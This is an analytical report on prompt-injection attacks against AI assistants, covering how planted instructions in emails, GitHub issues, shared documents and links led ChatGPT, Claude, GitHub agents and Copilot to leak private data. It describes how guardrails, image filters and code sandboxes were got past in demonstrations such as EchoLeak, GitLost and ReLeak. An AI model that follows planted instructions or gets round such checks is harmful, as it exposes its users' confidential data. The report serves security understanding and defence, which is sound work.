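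Scores from different system cards are hard to compare because the attackers improve too. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. Five months later, Shade succeeded in 7% of its coding attempts against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be that much weaker than Opus 4.6, so the test had probably become harder. In a test that used the computer's screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6, and 0.54% later succeeded against Opus 5. If the later test was also harder, that comparison understates the improvement.

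These gains seem to have lasted in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it covers, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

The model that reads an email may not be the one named on the product. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that when a safety classifier blocks a request, the product can pass it to Opus 4.8 to answer. Anthropic is right to include this substitution in its prompt-injection tests of Fable 5.1, because 31.5% of attempts in the browser test succeeded against Opus 4.8 when it had no extra safeguards.

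### What repeated attempts change

A low success rate is less reassuring when attempts take little effort. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Reducing the rate to 0.2% lowers that chance to 18%. But an attacker can raise it back to 63% by sending 500 emails instead of 100, and the extra 400 cost very little. In general, if a model is five times as resistant, an attacker needs about five times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

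The formula holds only if attempts are independent, meaning the result of one gives no information about the next. Anthropic's results for Opus 5 show that this assumption can be far from true. The last column below applies the formula to the average success rate in each test.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios that gave way | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
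| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Computer screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | about 40 |

Attempts succeeded in far fewer scenarios than the formula predicts, because the successes were concentrated in a few of them. In the screen test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, where roughly one attempt in thirteen worked. In each of the other thirteen scenarios, all 200 attempts failed.

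The average rate of 0.54% therefore describes none of the fourteen scenarios. Companies also cannot judge their own assistants' risk from a published average, because the risk can vary widely with the combination of tools, task and wording. Planted instructions may almost never work against one combination, while a patient attacker may succeed against another within a day.

Imagine, as an extreme case, that one assistant in a hundred always follows a certain planted instruction and the other ninety-nine never do. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who sends the same email a hundred times to one randomly chosen assistant still has only a 1% chance of success, because that assistant responds the same way every time. If the attacker instead sends one email to each of a hundred assistants chosen at random from a large population, the chance of reaching at least one vulnerable assistant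 is about 63%.

This makes mass mailing more attractive than repeatedly attacking one target. It also means failures can come in clusters. Employees of one company usually share the same model, connectors and settings, so an email that works on one employee's assistant will probably work on many others. Anthropic notes that a single planted passage in a public webpage or shared document can compromise any assistant that processes it.

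Attempts are also not independent when the attacker studies each failure and rewrites the next email. The fiftieth attempt may then be more likely to succeed than the first, in which case a calculation based on the first attempt's success rate will understate the danger.

Repeated attempts also leave traces that can expose an attacker. David C expects that most attackers will have to refine an attack before it works, and recommends that companies log enough to notice failed tool calls during this process. But these logs only cover attempts against the company's own assistant. Gray Swan's test consists of attacks that worked on several models, so an attacker may be able to develop an attack on another model and then need only a few attempts against the real target.

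## What have file and code-repository connectors exposed?

An attacker may only have to share a document or open a support ticket to reach an assistant through a file connector. Companies invite outsiders to do both, as when suppliers send price lists and customers report faults. The connector that reads this material can often also read contracts, salary records or unreleased code.

A code repository holds a project's files and their history. On GitHub, where companies store and share code, an organisation can have both public and private repositories. Anyone can normally open an issue (a ticket) on a public repository, so an assistant that helps with issues reads text from strangers. Its access token may also cover the organisation's private repositories.

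Security companies have demonstrated leaks through GitHub's MCP server, GitHub's automated workflows and ChatGPT's connection to Google Drive. In each case the researchers attacked accounts or repositories they had set up themselves.

### ChatGPT and a connected Google Drive

Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented a demonstration called AgentFlayer at the Black Hat security conference in 2025. They extracted API keys, which programs use to access other services, from a Drive account that OODA Loop's *A Single Poisoned Document Could Leak Secret Data Via ChatGPT* describes as a demonstration account.

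Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack in which a user had connected ChatGPT to Google Drive and uploaded a document from an untrusted source to get a summary. The document contained instructions that a person reading it would not notice. ChatGPT followed them, searching the Drive for API keys and putting the keys into the web address of an image. Because the chat window loads images automatically, the request for the image sent the keys to the researchers.

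Zenity calls this a zero-click attack because the victim never opens a link, though in this version the victim does have to give ChatGPT the document. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports instead that sharing the document with the victim was enough, and TechSpot describes the same route through Google Drive. Sharing a file lets the connector reach it, but ChatGPT would presumably still have to retrieve it while working on a request.

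Zenity Labs also considers a malicious employee, who doesn't need to get a file into the company from outside. The employee could plant instructions in every document they can edit and wait for colleagues to ask ChatGPT about one of them.

OpenAI had anticipated the image route, so ChatGPT already checked each image's address before loading it. The check blocked the researchers' first attempt, but they found a way around it. OpenAI then introduced mitigations for the specific technique, according to AllMind AI's *A Single Poisoned Document Could Leak ‘Secret’ Data Via ChatGPT*. That page is a short summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence of how thorough the fix was. Zenity argues that the same method would work against SharePoint, GitHub or any other connected store, but it demonstrates the method only on Drive and describes no real victims.

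### The GitHub MCP server

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 26 May, describes a user who has connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop application to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The user owns a public repository and several private ones. An attacker opens an issue on the public repository, which has no effect until the user asks Claude to look through the open issues.

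In the demonstration, Claude 4 Opus read the planted issue, then read the private repositories and wrote what it found into a pull request on the public repository. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's files, and anyone can read one on a public repository. This one revealed the test user's salary, a plan to move to South America and information about the private repositories.

No bug in the server made this possible. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the assistant could see private information because it was using the user's own account. Invariant Labs conclude that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, and that any assistant using it was exposed, whichever model it ran on. Claude models have since become much more resistant, so the same attempt would now fail more often, but an assistant can still be given the same permissions and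 leak private information if it is deceived.

A careful user could also have stopped the attack, because Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default. Invariant says many users choose to allow every call and stop watching, but it gives no figures. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents this as the researchers' suspicion.

Eleven weeks later, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would check tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, such as access tokens, and block them. GitHub presented this as a protection against instructions planted in issues and other public text. The check should stop an assistant from publishing a recognisable password or key. It probably would not have stopped the leak in Invariant's demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move abroad has no recognisable form. Invariant describes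 no attack on a real user.

### GitLost

Both of those demonstrations required a person to ask the assistant for something, but GitHub Agentic Workflows can start without a request. A team writes instructions in ordinary English, and an AI agent carries them out whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the opening of a new issue. The agent can run on Claude, GitHub Copilot or several other systems. GitHub released a technical preview in February 2026 and a public preview in June.

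On 6 July, Levi's *GitLost* described an attack by the security company Noma on one such workflow. The workflow started when a person or another automation assigned an issue to someone. It read the issue's title and text and could post a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

Noma's researchers opened an issue disguised as a routine request from a sales executive on the public repository. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README, a file that introduces a project, from a public and a private repository. It then posted both files in a public comment. An attacker would not have needed access to the organisation or stolen credentials.

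GitHub had designed the product with this sort of danger in mind. In *Under the hood* (2026), published in March, GitHub acknowledged that agents in these workflows must take in untrusted text. GitHub's June announcement (2026) listed read-only permissions by default, a sandbox, a firewall, validation of the agent's output and a scan of proposed changes. Read-only permissions don't prevent this kind of leak, because the agent only needs to read the private file and post an allowed comment. A firewall that blocks outside websites doesn't help either when the data appears on GitHub itself. Levi reports that GitHub's guardrails should have stopped the leak, but that the researchers got past them by repeatedly varying the request.

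Noma called GitLost a critical vulnerability, but Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blamed the workflow's configuration. GitHub's documentation partly supports the second view. According to the *Token Reference*, every workflow automatically receives a token that covers only one repository, and someone has to add a personal access token before an agent can read others. The workflow in the demonstration therefore had wider access than GitHub gives by default.

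But cross-repository access is a feature that GitHub documents and promotes. A team could follow the documentation, add the token and reasonably expect the guardrails to handle a hostile issue. In its security documentation, GitHub is clearer about the limits and warns that one of the security layers does not protect against permissions that someone assigned wrongly when creating a credential.

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and suggested adding a warning to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not added the warning or answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration. GitHub issued no security advisory or CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws), so administrators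 who rely on those channels could easily have missed the change. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, found no confirmed real-world exploitation as of September.

On public repositories, GitHub also hides text from an agent by default unless an owner, member or collaborator wrote it, so an outsider's issue would never reach the model. But workflows that sort incoming tickets have to read what strangers write, so GitHub's instructions for them are to turn the filter off.

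*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a compromise in which a project's maintainer approves individual issues before the agent reads them. The maintainer may catch an odd request, but Noma's issue was written to look ordinary, and a busy maintainer might well have approved it. The filter also treats everything in a private repository as approved, which leaves room for an attack by a malicious employee. GitHub Next states that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". The system records which data came from a private repository but does not yet stop the agent from posting it publicly.

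GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October 2026. The release included isolated environments called enclaves, which Rojas (2026) describes in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* as a way to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. How much they help will depend on how teams set them up. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the product's standard protections don't cover workflows that give the agent direct permission to write or add custom jobs.

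### Would a narrower token have prevented the leaks?

A token limited to the public repository would have prevented both GitHub leaks. The model could still have followed the instructions in the planted issue, but GitHub would have refused its request for the private files. In Invariant's demonstration, the limit would not have interfered with the user's request, which concerned only the public repository's issues. In GitLost, the workflow's automatic token already had that limit, and the leak required wider access.

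Limiting an assistant to one repository works well on GitHub because it restricts both what the assistant can read and where it can write. Anything it posts there is visible only to people who could already see that repository's contents. This protection holds as long as the assistant has no other way to send data out.

Limiting the Google Drive connector would have given only partial protection, because ChatGPT still had a way to send data out. If the connector had been restricted to one folder, API keys stored elsewhere would have been safe, but the attacker could still have taken anything in that folder. The planted document arrived as an upload and the data left through an image, and neither step depended on how much of the Drive the connector could search.

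An assistant restricted to the invented firm's project site could still leak the site's 300 files, probably the ones a competitor who knows about the project would want.

Limits on reading also do little to stop an assistant from publishing material it needed for its work. In September 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reported a real exposure that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. The leak was accidental, so nobody had to deceive the agents, and it exposed far more than any of the demonstrations. If the agents needed to see those screens for their work, a narrower read token would have made little difference. A ban on posting to public repositories would have addressed the failure more directly.

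### The case for searching across stores

People connect assistants to their files largely because they don't know where the answer is. Zenity Labs give the example of an employee who asks ChatGPT a question instead of searching the company's manuals on SharePoint. An assistant that can open only one folder is of little use to someone who doesn't know which folder to choose.

Programmers have a similar need. A customer may report a bug in a public application that is caused by a private library, and an agent confined to the public repository cannot find the cause. Alex Devkar, a senior vice president at the car retailer Carvana, praised Agentic Workflows in GitHub's June announcement for handling changes that span multiple repositories. The need he describes is common, although a GitHub customer's quotation in a product announcement is not neutral evidence.

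Invariant Labs recommends giving assistants access only to the repositories they need, but it makes the same objection to fixed token limits, saying that traditional token permissions can be too rigid. It proposes rules that software enforces while the assistant works, and it sells software that does this. In its example, an assistant can choose any repository at the start of a session but cannot then open another. That rule would have stopped the leak in Invariant's demonstration, but it would also stop an agent from tracing a fault from the public application into the private library.

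The argument for broad access is much stronger when an employee searches internal files and reads the answer privately than when a workflow answers strangers in public. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi attributes the leak to a mismatch between the agent's wide permissions and the public source of its input. A company can keep the wide permissions and change another part of the workflow. For example, SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma also advises restricting what agents can post publicly.

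An agent could, for example, investigate a customer's report across private repositories and send its findings to an engineer, who writes the public reply. GitHub supports a lighter version, in which the workflow pauses until a reviewer approves the agent's proposed post. Both arrangements use some of the staff time that the automation was supposed to save, and the reviewer has to recognise private information in an otherwise helpful answer.

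## What can leak when an assistant searches a whole organisation's data?

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches across more stores than the file connectors do. An employee can ask about a supplier and get one answer drawn from mail, files, chats and meetings, without choosing where to look. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown that an attacker could exploit an employee's Copilot search with a single email or link.

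### How Copilot finds an answer

If the purchasing manager asks Copilot what the firm last agreed with a supplier, Copilot queries Microsoft Graph. That query can cover the manager's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history, according to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Copilot adds the most relevant passages to the model's context, and the model writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

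Search systems prepare an index in advance because reading every file for each question would take too long. A simple index records which documents contain which words. A semantic index also turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way and returns the passages with the closest lists. A search for supplier discounts can therefore return a clause headed "rebate schedule". Microsoft has not published the details of Copilot's retrieval engine, so outsiders don't know exactly how it ranks results.

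The manager doesn't choose which documents the model reads. With Copilot, an ordinary question about delivery dates can bring in a stranger's email because it looks relevant. In the GitHub demonstration, the user had at least asked the assistant to look through issues that strangers could write.

The model's context also holds only a small part of what the manager can open. An attack that steals from that context gets the passages Copilot has already retrieved and the conversation so far. An attacker who can make Copilot run a new search could reach anything the manager can open.

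### Why one interface raises the stakes

Taler (2026) writes in *SearchLeak* that Copilot works with the user's "full graph permissions", so someone who controls its searches gets the user's access without signing in. In the invented firm, a manipulated assistant could combine a supplier's contract with the chat in which colleagues discussed its weak points and the calendar entry for the next negotiation. A competitor would learn more from the three together than from the contract alone.

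Even before an administrator adds any connectors, an assistant that can read a mailbox meets two of Willison's three conditions for data theft, because it has access to private data and reads untrusted content. The attacker still needs the third, a way to send the data out.

A single interface does have a security advantage, because Microsoft runs the whole service and can repair a flaw for every customer at once. A company that used a dozen separate connectors for its mail, files and chats would depend on each connector's developer to fix its flaws.

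### Files that nobody noticed were open

Copilot can expose a file to the wrong employee with no attacker involved. Suppose someone in human resources saves a draft list of redundancies on a site that all staff can open. Nobody finds it for two years because nobody has a reason to browse that site. Then an employee asks Copilot what changes the company is planning, and the answer quotes the list. Every access check worked correctly, because the employee already had permission to open the file.

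Security teams call this oversharing. It is older than AI assistants. An employee using SharePoint's ordinary search box might have found the same list, but only by suspecting that it existed and guessing its wording. With semantic search, an employee can find it without doing either, so a company can no longer count on obscurity to hide a badly shared file.

Oversharing also makes an attacker's job easier. If only five people can open the redundancy list, a planted email has to work on one of their assistants, but if all 2,000 employees can open it, the email can work on any of 2,000 assistants. At a success rate of 0.1% per assistant, and assuming independent attempts, the attacker's chance of reaching the list rises from about 0.5% to 86%. The second figure is probably too high, because attacks tend to have the same result on assistants with the same model and settings, but the file is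 still much easier to steal.

Companies can reduce both risks by correcting the permissions, or by applying sensitivity labels, which mark a file as confidential and can restrict its use. The work is slow because some wide sharing is deliberate. For example, a script that closed every site open to all employees would also hide the holiday policy, which staff need to find.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security. Willison writes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had released a fix by the time it published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June.

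The attack started with an email from outside the company that the victim did not have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot a question that seemed related to the email, Copilot retrieved it and the model followed the instructions in it. As in the Google Drive demonstration, private information then leaked through the web address of an image that the browser loaded automatically.

The attacker could steal anything in the model's context. Ravia lists the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from Microsoft Graph, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. In a new conversation, the attacker would have had to wait for the user to ask a question that made Copilot retrieve both the planted email and something worth stealing.

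Several safeguards failed. A classifier that Microsoft had trained to catch planted instructions did not recognise the email as hostile. Ravia attributes this to a shortage of good training data on such attacks, which can take almost any topic, tone or language. A filter meant to remove outside links and images missed some of them. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would pass a request on to an outside address. Seeing the email listed among Copilot's sources might have alerted the user, but the researchers could stop Copilot from listing it.

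According to Ravia, administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack, and Microsoft confirmed that it had affected no customers. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) is a copy of the public record, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after publication.

The same record lists two severity scores for the flaw on the ten-point CVSS scale, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high, but only Microsoft judged that the harm could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data.

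### Was "LLM scope violation" a new kind of attack?

Aim Labs introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened inside the model in EchoLeak. Ravia defines it as a case where an attacker's instructions, arriving in untrusted input, make the model draw on trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. This sense of "scope" is unrelated to the scopes of an access token. In EchoLeak, an email from outside the company determined what the model did with the company's internal information.

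Ravia argues that naming a problem more narrowly can lead to a narrower and better defence. Programmers once grouped many memory errors under the name "buffer overflows". Naming one type, the stack overflow, helped them develop a specific check that stops it in most cases.

Willison (2025) doubts that this is a new pattern or needs its own term, and sees EchoLeak as another result of models mixing trusted and untrusted text.

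Willison seems right about the mechanism, but Ravia's term suggests a rule that software could enforce: text from outside the organisation should not be able to direct what happens to data from inside it. Willison and Bista discussed a similar rule, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Either rule needs software that records the origin of every passage, because the model can't be relied on to track it.

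### SearchLeak

A year later, Varonis Threat Labs found a way for an attacker to choose what Copilot searched for. SearchLeak, another research demonstration, used a link to a genuine Microsoft address. When the victim clicked it, Copilot's enterprise search opened and treated text in the link as the victim's own request. The attacker did not have to plant an email or document for Copilot to retrieve. Anti-phishing tools were unlikely to block the link because it led to Microsoft.

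According to Taler, an attacker could reach the victim's emails, meeting details, SharePoint documents and OneDrive files, including salary information and acquisition plans. The attack that the report describes step by step steals only the title of an email, which can still be valuable because some services put a sign-in code in the subject line. Taler bases the larger claims on how much Copilot can search, and does not show the theft of a whole file.

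The enterprise version's guardrails did not stop instructions delivered through a link, although Varonis had already used the same technique against the consumer version. A second safeguard made images in Copilot's answer harmless only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already requested the image. The list of approved image sources included Microsoft's search engine Bing, which would fetch an outside address on request. Taler notes that the attack needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped it.

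Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), its advisory for CVE-2026-42824, on 4 June. Microsoft reported no exploitation and said it had already fully mitigated the flaw. The press reported Varonis's findings on 15 June.

The severity scores differ here too. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it 6.5, as The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026) points out, while the National Vulnerability Database later gave it 7.5. The change history in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on the tracking site CVEfeed, shows that Microsoft treated the attack as needing action by the victim and the database did not. Varonis's attack needs a click, so Microsoft's lower score fits the published evidence better.

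### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click routes for stealing data through Copilot. It came from the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs after the network company Cato Networks bought Aim Security. ReLeak was research, and Cato knows of no real attack that used these flaws, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes it as a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

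All three routes began as EchoLeak had, with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Copilot could then draw on private information that the user had permission to access. Microsoft's protections against planted instructions failed each time, but the routes differed in how the data got out.

In CVE-2026-124115, Copilot placed private information in an image address, and Bing passed it to an outside server. Antipov compares this with SearchLeak's channel, which required a click.

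The second, CVE-2026-124132, used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that Copilot could save a file with confidential data embedded in a link, and that the data left the organisation when Microsoft's background systems processed the file. In Cato's tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the file, so closing the chat would not have stopped it.

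The third, CVE-2026-78501, used the tool that Copilot uses to run Python code. According to Microsoft's documentation, the tool's sandbox allows no network traffic in or out, but the researchers got past that restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Custom assistants made in Copilot Studio can use the same tool, but according to Antipov, nobody has confirmed whether they had the flaw.

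Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code tool on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. Faisal reports that Microsoft rated the code flaw critical, with a score of 8.6, which Antipov says was raised from 7.4. The other two flaws had no confirmed public scores when Cato published.

The evidence that nobody exploited ReLeak is weaker than for the earlier flaws. The summary above Faisal's article attributes the statement that no customers were affected to Microsoft, but the article itself attributes it only to Cato. Microsoft is much better placed than Cato to know, because it runs the service.

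### The routes compared

| Disclosure | Entry point | User action | Outbound channel | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Ask Copilot a related question | Image request, passed on by a Microsoft service | By 11 June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link to a Microsoft address | Click the link | Image request, passed on by Bing | By 4 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Email | Ask Copilot a related question | Image request, passed on by Bing | 15 November 2026 |
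| ReLeak, files | Email | Ask Copilot a related question | Link in a generated file, followed by Microsoft's servers | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Ask Copilot a related question | Direct connection from the code sandbox | 17 September 2026 |

In all five routes, the last step to the attacker ran from Microsoft's servers, not the customer's network. A company that watched only its own network for connections to unfamiliar sites would probably have missed all five.

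### Has too little improved?

Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The image route is the best evidence for this. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by early June, yet within three months Cato reported another way to get data out through Bing. The two routes may have used different functions of the search engine, but SearchLeak had already shown that approving a service that fetches outside addresses is dangerous.

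Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak* made this complaint in 2025, arguing that the same techniques still worked almost a year after researchers had disclosed that attack path. There are also more cases than the three already named. Microsoft published an advisory on another Copilot disclosure flaw on 7 May 2026, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported in August on CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that Varonis had found and Microsoft had patched.

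In Microsoft's defence, it closed every reported route on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. It has also become faster. EchoLeak took up to five months from report to fix, while the ReLeak code flaw took four to seven weeks and the other two took twelve to sixteen weeks. Microsoft says it publishes advisories for flaws it has already fixed in order to be transparent, but the SearchLeak advisory doesn't explain what Microsoft changed.

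Microsoft's classifiers, output filters, image restrictions and sandbox each give an attack another chance to fail, but their combined protection is harder to judge because it depends on whether attackers adapt. If three layers each independently stopped 90% of randomly drawn attacks, only one attack in a thousand would get through. A patient attacker instead works on each layer until something gets past it. Cato did this with AI agents that wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt.

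Those agents also make the number of disclosures a poor measure of progress, because easier searching can turn up more flaws even in a product that is getting safer. Cato's finding shows that Copilot could still be deceived in the summer of 2026, but the published accounts give no success rate and don't compare the effort involved with what EchoLeak took. Copilot may have become much harder to deceive since EchoLeak, as the best models have in other tests.

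Cato's criticism is fair if it means that Copilot still cannot reliably separate instructions from the material it reads. After EchoLeak, The Decoder reported that Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, believed a real fix would need a new system architecture, or at least a clear separation of instructions from data sources. ReLeak suggests that Microsoft had not achieved that separation a year later. The criticism is less fair to Microsoft's repairs, which have been prompt enough that no attacker is known to have used any of these routes. Cato sells products for securing AI, so it gains when customers doubt Microsoft's built-in defences.

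Microsoft controls the model, the filters and the servers, so customers can do little about the flaws, but they can control who can open which files. Correcting those permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak or ReLeak, but it would have reduced the data a manipulated assistant could find.

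## How do web and HTTP tools carry data out or reach internal systems?

In SearchLeak and ReLeak, the last step was a request from one of Microsoft's servers to an outside address. An assistant with a web tool makes requests like this in its normal work, and they can carry private data to an outside server. Because the requests start from a machine inside the network, they can also reach internal addresses that are closed to outsiders. Security engineers call this second risk server-side request forgery (SSRF).

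### Why a tool that only reads can send data

A web address identifies a site and what the visitor wants from it. When someone searches an online shop for printer paper, the words "printer paper" usually become part of the address. The shop needs the whole address to return the results, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses people request.

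An attacker who owns a site can steal private data just by getting an assistant to request an address on that site that contains the data, whatever page comes back. A tool that can't submit forms or upload files can still make this request. The user may not notice, because software often loads images and link previews in the background.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how easily users could miss data leaving this way. They gave an assistant an invented secret and asked it to summarise webpages containing planted instructions. A request reached the researchers' server in 423 of 480 runs, and the assistant's answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the assistant never contacted that server.

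The success rate is weak evidence about current products, because the assistant used a small, older open model with minimal instructions and the researchers put the secret directly into its context. But the finding about harmless answers probably applies more widely, because a model can write a good summary whether or not it has also made a request it shouldn't have.

### Who makes the request

A company's chance of noticing a leak depends on whose computer contacts the outside site.

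| Who makes the request | Typical case | What the company's own monitoring can detect |
|---|---|---|
| The user's browser | An image in the chat window | The request, if the company inspects its web traffic |
| The provider's server | A page that the assistant opens | Nothing, unless the provider shares its logs |
| A trusted intermediary | A search engine or chat service that fetches an address | At most, the contact with the trusted service |

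In the Google Drive demonstration against ChatGPT, the browser sent the request from the user's own device. A company can monitor and filter such requests from devices it manages, and can do the same for an MCP server on an employee's laptop.

Intermediaries are harder to monitor because contact with them looks normal. Bing was the intermediary in SearchLeak, and chat services can be intermediaries too. Willison (2024) explains in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that Slack and Discord fetch any link posted in a conversation to show its title and a picture. If a deceived assistant posts a link that contains private data, the chat service sends that data to the linked server without anyone clicking the link. The security company PromptArmor gives the same warning about assistants used through Telegram or Slack.

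### ShadowLeak

*ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security company Radware, demonstrates a data leak from the provider's servers through Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads sources and writes reports. The user has connected the agent to a work Gmail account and allowed it to browse the web. An attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user asks the agent to research the day's emails, it finds an employee's name and address in another message and includes them in a request to the attacker's server. The user doesn't have to open the attacker's email.

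Radware found that ChatGPT checked image addresses but had no similar check for the addresses Deep Research could open from OpenAI's servers. A company's web gateway and device monitoring could not help either.

Radware demonstrated the theft only with Gmail. It argued that the same method would work with Outlook, Google Drive, SharePoint, Teams and GitHub, which is plausible because the agent could read outsiders' text in all of them and the data could leave by the same route. Radware says its final version succeeded every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many it ran. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports a 50% success rate for what appears to be the same email.

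Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. In The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, a Radware spokesperson said the company had not seen anyone exploit it. This is weak evidence that no one did, because any traces would be on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI did not mention exploitation in the statement The Record quotes.

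Radware (2026) later announced ZombieAgent, another zero-click method of stealing data from ChatGPT. According to BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data*, OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025.

### Reprompt and CoSnitch

Varonis, the company behind SearchLeak, published two more demonstrations in 2026, both against Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, which is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Both started with a click on the same kind of link that SearchLeak used, but Copilot then sent the data out by opening an outside address itself.

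Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack that needed no connectors. The attack could reach the user's name, location and past conversations, and Varonis says an attacker could also have asked for a summary of the files the user had opened that day. The theft could continue after the user closed the chat. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* reports that Microsoft had patched the flaw by 14 January 2026, and BeyondMachines' *Reprompt* says nobody had detected real attacks.

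Varonis states that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. BeyondMachines credits the product's auditing, data loss prevention rules and administrator restrictions for this. That explanation is doubtful, at least for auditing, which records a theft but doesn't prevent it. Microsoft 365 Copilot also later proved vulnerable to SearchLeak.

According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), one click could let an attacker search any Gmail, Google Drive, calendar or OneDrive account that the victim had connected to Copilot. In a test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password. A related weakness allowed a webpage to add instructions to Copilot's long-term memory when the user asked for a summary of the page. Those instructions stayed until the user deleted them, even after a password change.

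Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, but Microsoft did not release the fix until 18 August 2026. TechRadar lists the flaw as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, and reports that users did not have to install anything. Varonis saw no evidence of exploitation.

The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as affected too. That is probably a mistake, since the OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and Varonis names only Copilot Personal. A flaw in a consumer assistant can still expose company data if an employee connects a work account to it. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* recommends using Microsoft 365 Copilot for work data where available, because it has auditing and data-loss controls that Copilot Personal lacked.

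### Requests that reach internal systems

Server-side request forgery is older than AI assistants. Many web services fetch URLs for their users, for example to import data. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* explains that the flaw arises when an attacker can direct those requests to an unexpected target. Internal systems may accept a request from the service that they would refuse from someone outside the network.

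A common target is the cloud metadata service, an internal address where a program running in a data centre can look up its settings and get access tokens. Cloud providers make it reachable only from inside because anyone who can query it may be able to act as that program.

The security company Tenable found this flaw in Copilot Studio in 2024. Custom assistants built there could send web requests, but Microsoft blocked requests to sensitive internal addresses. The researchers got past the block partly with a redirect, a reply that sends a request on to another address. They obtained a token from the metadata service and used it to read and write to an internal Microsoft database. They could also reach other machines on the local network.

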